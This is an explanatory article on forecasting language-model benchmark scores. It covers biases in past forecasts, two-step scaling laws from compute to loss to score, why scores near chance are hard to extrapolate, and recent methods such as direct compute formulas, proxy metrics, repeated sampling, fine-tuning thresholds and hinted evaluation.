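Of the eleven forecasts of test scores, six were too low, four were too high and one was close. The two with starting scores below 10% were both too low, by more than 30 points each. Among the rest, the starting score had little bearing on whether a forecast was too high or too low. Starting scores ranged from 24% to about 66% for the forecasts that were too high, and from 24.5% to 67.5% for those that were too low.

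Two cases are weak evidence that forecasters are biased toward low forecasts, and the limits of a percentage scale explain part of the pattern. A forecast of 12.7% can be at most 12.7 points too high, but it can be 87.3 points too low. Large errors on a test with a low starting score are therefore almost certain to be underestimates, even if forecasters have no bias. Suppose ten tests start at 5%, and a year later eight have reached 10% and two have reached 50%. A forecaster who predicted 10% for all ten would be right about eight, but people would remember the two large underestimates.

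Forecasters have also overestimated some quantities that started low, other than test scores. Carbon removal was close to zero in 2022, and they overestimated it thirtyfold or more. Public concern about technology also started near zero and rose less than they expected. A low start seems to lead to underestimates only when something else is raising the quantity quickly, as spending and new training methods raised language models' test scores after 2020.

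People also retell these cases because they are surprising. Writers tell the story of the Minerva forecast more often than the CIFAR-10 one, although both came from the same exercise. *Perceptrons* and Go are famous because the pessimists were wrong. Researchers abandoned many other methods after poor early results, and nobody tells the story of the ones that would never have worked. Surveys and tournaments avoid some of this selection, but their organisers still tend to pick tests on which they expect scores to change.

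These forecasts also come from an unusual period, since nearly all the test scores in the table are for language models between 2021 and 2025, when developers were rapidly increasing their spending. Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s saw early successes and mostly expected too much. A fairer check would start with every test on which the best system scored below 10% at publication, including tests that researchers later dropped, and record the best score after one, two and five years. Forecasters could then see how often a score like 6.9% is followed by a jump and how often by several more years near zero.

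## Predicting large models from small ones

In 2021, people forecasting the best MATH score had to guess how much developers would spend and which methods they would invent. Developers can remove most of this uncertainty by training a series of small models with one recipe, then forecasting the score of a larger model trained the same way. If the small models predict that score poorly even when only scale changes, their weakness itself makes forecasting hard. If they predict it well, the public forecasts probably failed because methods and spending changed.

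### From computing power to loss to score

The usual forecast has two steps. The first uses a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's pretraining loss to its size and its training text:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text. The other five values come from fitting the formula to small models. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Training takes computing power in proportion to N × D, so if developers always choose the best balance for their budget C, the formula becomes

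loss = E + K / C^γ

where γ = αβ / (α + β). The second step turns the loss into a test score with an S-shaped curve:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(loss − M)))

Here b is the score from guessing and a + b is the highest possible score. M is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply the score climbs.

Suppose a developer has trained three models with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, and their losses follow 1.6 + 1.6 / C^0.1, where C is training compute in units of 10¹⁸ operations. The models take a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Both curves in the table have b = 25, a = 70 and k = 10, but M is 2.1 in the first and 1.8 in the second.

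| Operations | Loss | Score on first curve (%) | Score on second curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.20 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.87 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.61 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| 10²² | 2.24 | 39 | 26 |
| 10²³ | 2.11 | 59 | 28 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.00 | 76 | 33 |

On a test of 1,000 questions, luck typically shifts a guesser's score by about 1.4 points, so both curves fit the three small models' scores equally well. Yet the curves' forecasts for 10²⁴ operations differ by 43 points. The test would need roughly 45,000 questions for the third model's score to show which curve is right. The loss forecast is perfect in this example, so all the uncertainty comes from the second step.

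Real models can present the same problem. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) studied Delphi, a series of open models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed near zero until about 10²² operations, and the largest model scored 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the three smallest models overestimated the scores of the larger ones. When fitted to all models up to 10²⁰ operations, the curve predicted a score 13 points too low for the largest model. Adding models up to 10²² operations reduced that error only to 12 points.

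### Why many scores follow no simple trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), plotting scores against a simple transformation of the loss gave a straight line. On the others, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much, showed no trend or fell as models improved.

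Lourie and his co-authors got the 39% by classifying the shapes of existing results, so it is not the share of forecasts that came true. They counted a sudden rise as irregular even though an S-shaped curve might describe it well.

Small changes in setup also altered the trends. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure loss on the same text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, which training collection looked better depended on whether that text was web pages or program code. Lourie and colleagues also compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks and found different trends on three. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one group's results but followed a clean trend in the other's; the groups had given models different numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one group's results seemed to have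 no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the irregularity to the way multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into scores. A model spreads its probability over every possible continuation of the text, including many that are not among the options. For example, a small model might give the right option 2% and the most probable wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The right option's probability has doubled, but the model's answer has changed from right to wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options.

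Schaeffer and his co-authors measured how closely scores on each question correlated with training compute, across five model families and twelve tests. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total for all the options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Marking answers right or wrong reduced the share further. The Brier score, which is continuous but uses the probabilities of all the options, did not restore the correlation. A continuous metric therefore helps only if it leaves out the wrong options, but then it no longer measures which answer the model would pick.

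### Skipping the loss

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got better results by forecasting scores directly from computing power. Their formula is

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the score as a fraction, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. If one model scores 30% and another with ten times the computing power scores 45%, −ln Q falls from 1.20 to 0.80, or by about a third. Another tenfold increase should reduce it by a third again, to 0.53, which corresponds to a score of 59%.

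Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many operations. The average error over twelve tests was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. In a separate comparison of methods, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the two-step method's larger errors to its second step, which can magnify an error in the loss forecast.

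Compounding errors cannot be the whole explanation. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) removed any error from the first step by using the true later loss as input to the S-shaped curve, and the score forecasts were still off by an average of 3.6 points across 66 tasks. They then trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs. From the first fifth of a new run's scores and the probabilities that the model being trained gave to individual pieces of text, the network forecast the remaining scores with an average error of 2.0 points. A version that received only average probabilities did worse, so averaging seems to discard useful information.

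The Apple results look much more encouraging than the 39% figure, but the two measure different things. Krajewski and colleagues used popular tests and one training recipe, and they excluded from the fit any model that scored less than 5 points above guessing. When they trained models on C4, a collection of general web text, scores on mathematics and programming were no better than chance, so the formula could not be fitted to them.

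### Scaling laws in very small models

The first step, predicting loss from computing power, has a better reputation, but researchers have often found it unreliable for models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that the cause is poor tuning of the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how large each adjustment to the parameters should be. They tried many random combinations of settings on models with 4 to 34 million parameters, fitted a scaling law to the best results, and tested it on models with up to 268 million.

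No law was visible with 4 combinations of settings at each model size, and 16 were too few to estimate one. With 64, the law was clear but the estimate was imprecise, and with 256 the estimate was accurate. Good combinations are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A random search would therefore need about 13 tries on average to find a good combination for the smaller model and about 4 for the larger.

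In this narrow sense, small models are harder to improve. But a training run at 4 million parameters uses about a thousandth as much compute as one at 134 million, so the longer search still uses far less compute in total.

Even an accurate law becomes unreliable far from the data. When Lourie and colleagues fitted it to separate samples of training runs, the curves agreed near the small models but gave very different values of E, which determines the loss of very large ones. This also made it hard to compare two transformer designs. The one that did worse in the experiments seemed to win eventually if each design had its own E, but not if both had the same E. They recommend comparing designs near the data and checking how hard each is to tune, not just extending the curves.

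### Forecasts from worked solutions and from public models

A model that cannot solve a problem may still be able to follow someone else's solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* to build substitutes for test scores, called proxy metrics. They gave a model expert solutions and measured how well it predicted each next piece of text, for example by checking whether the right piece was among its top five predictions. They tried 80 of these metrics.

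Patel and colleagues then used early versions of a model with 7 billion parameters to forecast its scores at the end of training, after about 18 times as many steps. On ten multiple-choice tests, the average error was 2.4 points with a proxy metric, 5.9 with the loss and 5.5 with computing power. This was a single training run, so it does not show that the method can predict large models from small ones. No proxy metric was best in every case, and they did not test score forecasts on hard reasoning problems.

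Their other experiment did compare models of different sizes, but it forecast only a ranking. In over 85% of pairs, results from models with as few as 4 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections of training data would be better for a model with a billion parameters. The small models used about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's computing power. A developer choosing between collections needs only the order, and small models can show that even if nobody can forecast the scores.

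Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how forecasts hold up as methods change. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98% of publicly tested models stayed below after further training. They fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard problems from MATH, newer models kept scoring above the boundary fitted to older models with the same pretraining compute.

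These studies tested different things:

| Study | What they examined | Distance of forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues, 2025 | Shape of existing trends | None | 39% of 46 tasks regular |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores of larger models, same recipe | Up to 6.7 times the compute | Off by 2.0 points |
| Patel and colleagues | Later scores of one model in training | About 18 times the steps | Off by 2.4 points |
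| Zhang and colleagues | Near-best scores of newer models | Later period, same range of compute | Stable on four of six tests |
| Lourie and colleagues, 2026 | Loss of larger models | Up to 8 times the parameters | Accurate after heavy tuning |

Most of these findings are compatible. A loss law can hold in tiny models while their test scores stay at chance, and a boundary can be stable for years without showing what ten times the computing power would bring. The disagreement is about whether to forecast through an intermediate measure. Krajewski and colleagues found that using one added error, whereas Patel and colleagues more than halved the error by using a better one. Nobody seems to have compared the direct formula with proxy metrics on the same series of models, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

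### Ways to get information from models at the floor

Continuous metrics require the least extra work, because researchers can often calculate them from results they already have. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average log pass rate on a programming test from models that used as little as a thousandth of its computing power, according to Krajewski and colleagues. But some abilities still appear suddenly on continuous metrics, as the dispute over emergent abilities showed.

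How well small models predict large ones also depends on the test. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, divided the spread of different models' scores on a test by the random variation in one model's score late in training. This ratio explained 63% of the variation in how reliably small models' rankings held for larger ones. Averaging scores from several late versions of a model reduced the random variation, but required saving and testing more versions.

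Repeated sampling can measure success rates so low that a model would normally score zero on an ordinary test. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) uses a method called PassUntil, in which a model attempts a problem until it has succeeded r times. If that takes K attempts, its success rate is roughly r/K. The method can distinguish a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts from one that succeeds once in 10,000.

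Precise estimates take many attempts, because the relative error is about 1/√r, where r is the number of successes. The method's inventors set r as low as 1 or 2 to save computing power, so an estimate for one problem can easily be wrong by half. Getting the error down to 10% would take 100 successes, or about 10 million attempts at a success rate of one in 100,000. Researchers also need an easy way to check answers, and the method adds little on multiple-choice tests, where guesses often succeed.

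Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, can make an ability appear in a weaker model. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, described the score as flat until the loss falls below a threshold T:

score = B + S × max(T − loss, 0)

They found that more fine-tuning examples let the rise begin at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model. With n examples, the threshold followed

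T(n) = k(log n)^α + c

The researchers fitted a curve to results from many fine-tuned models, then extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. On four tests, they predicted the loss at which the ability would appear to within 0.1 of the true value. In some cases, the forecast worked using only models trained with up to a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. If training compute triples every year, that gives about 15 months of warning. The method requires many fine-tuning runs and suitable training examples, and it predicts when scores will start to rise but not how high they will go.

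Van Adrichem and colleagues made the test easier by giving models hints. In one version, the model sees the beginning of a worked solution; in another, it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model influences its choice of each next piece of text. They fitted a single S-shaped curve in which the score depends on

β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃

where H is the amount of help. A hint then has the same effect as a certain amount of extra computing power. Small models score above zero with hints, so researchers can fit the curve to those scores and set H to zero to forecast a larger model without help.

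Hints from a stronger model made it possible to forecast Delphi's score to within 3 points across a thousandfold increase in computing power. Across several model families and tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. However, the main results leave out families in which no model scored above zero without hints, so we can't tell from them how often the method would predict an improvement that never came. The method also requires correct solutions or a stronger model, and developers may have neither for the hardest unsolved problems.

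### When weak models are informative

The two-step formula shows why scores must be above the floor. While scores are low, the S-shaped curve is close to

score − b ≈ a × e^(−k(loss − M))

so the logarithm of score − b falls in a straight line as loss rises. Two models clearly above the floor determine that line, and a third can check it. For a model at the floor, score − b is mostly luck.

Weak models' scores can show that a rise has begun well before they show how high it will go. In the earlier example, halving a and raising M by 0.07 would barely change the first curve's low scores, even at 28%, but would lower the forecast for 10²⁴ operations from 76% to about 55%.

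A sound forecast also requires that the method stay the same. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the S-shaped curve's error was about four times as large for model families with different designs and training text as for new runs of a familiar kind. The rising boundary in mathematics shows the same problem over time, as does Minerva's result on MATH. A technique that helps only large models can also break the trend, and tests on small models would not reveal this in advance.

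Even a forecaster with a perfect scaling law must know how fast inputs will grow to put a date on a forecast. On the first curve in the example, a model reaches 59% with a thousand times the computing power of the largest of the small models. That increase takes about five years if computing power quadruples every year and about ten if it doubles.

Finally, the extrapolation must be short compared with the range of the data. Suppose two measurements, each with a typical error σ, are a distance s apart, and a forecaster extends the line through them by a further distance h. The forecast's typical error is

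σ × √((1 + h/s)² + (h/s)²)

which is 1.6σ when h is half of s, 2.2σ when they are equal and 5σ when h is three times s. This assumes that the straight line is right. The 2021 estimate for MATH extended a line by 26 tenfold increases in size from two models only 1.2 tenfold increases apart. Errors in the two scores would be about 32 times as large at that distance.

Forecasters can test a method by setting aside their largest models and predicting those models' scores from the scores of the smaller ones. But if all the models score at the floor, a forecast of no change will pass this test even if scores start to rise in models only slightly larger.
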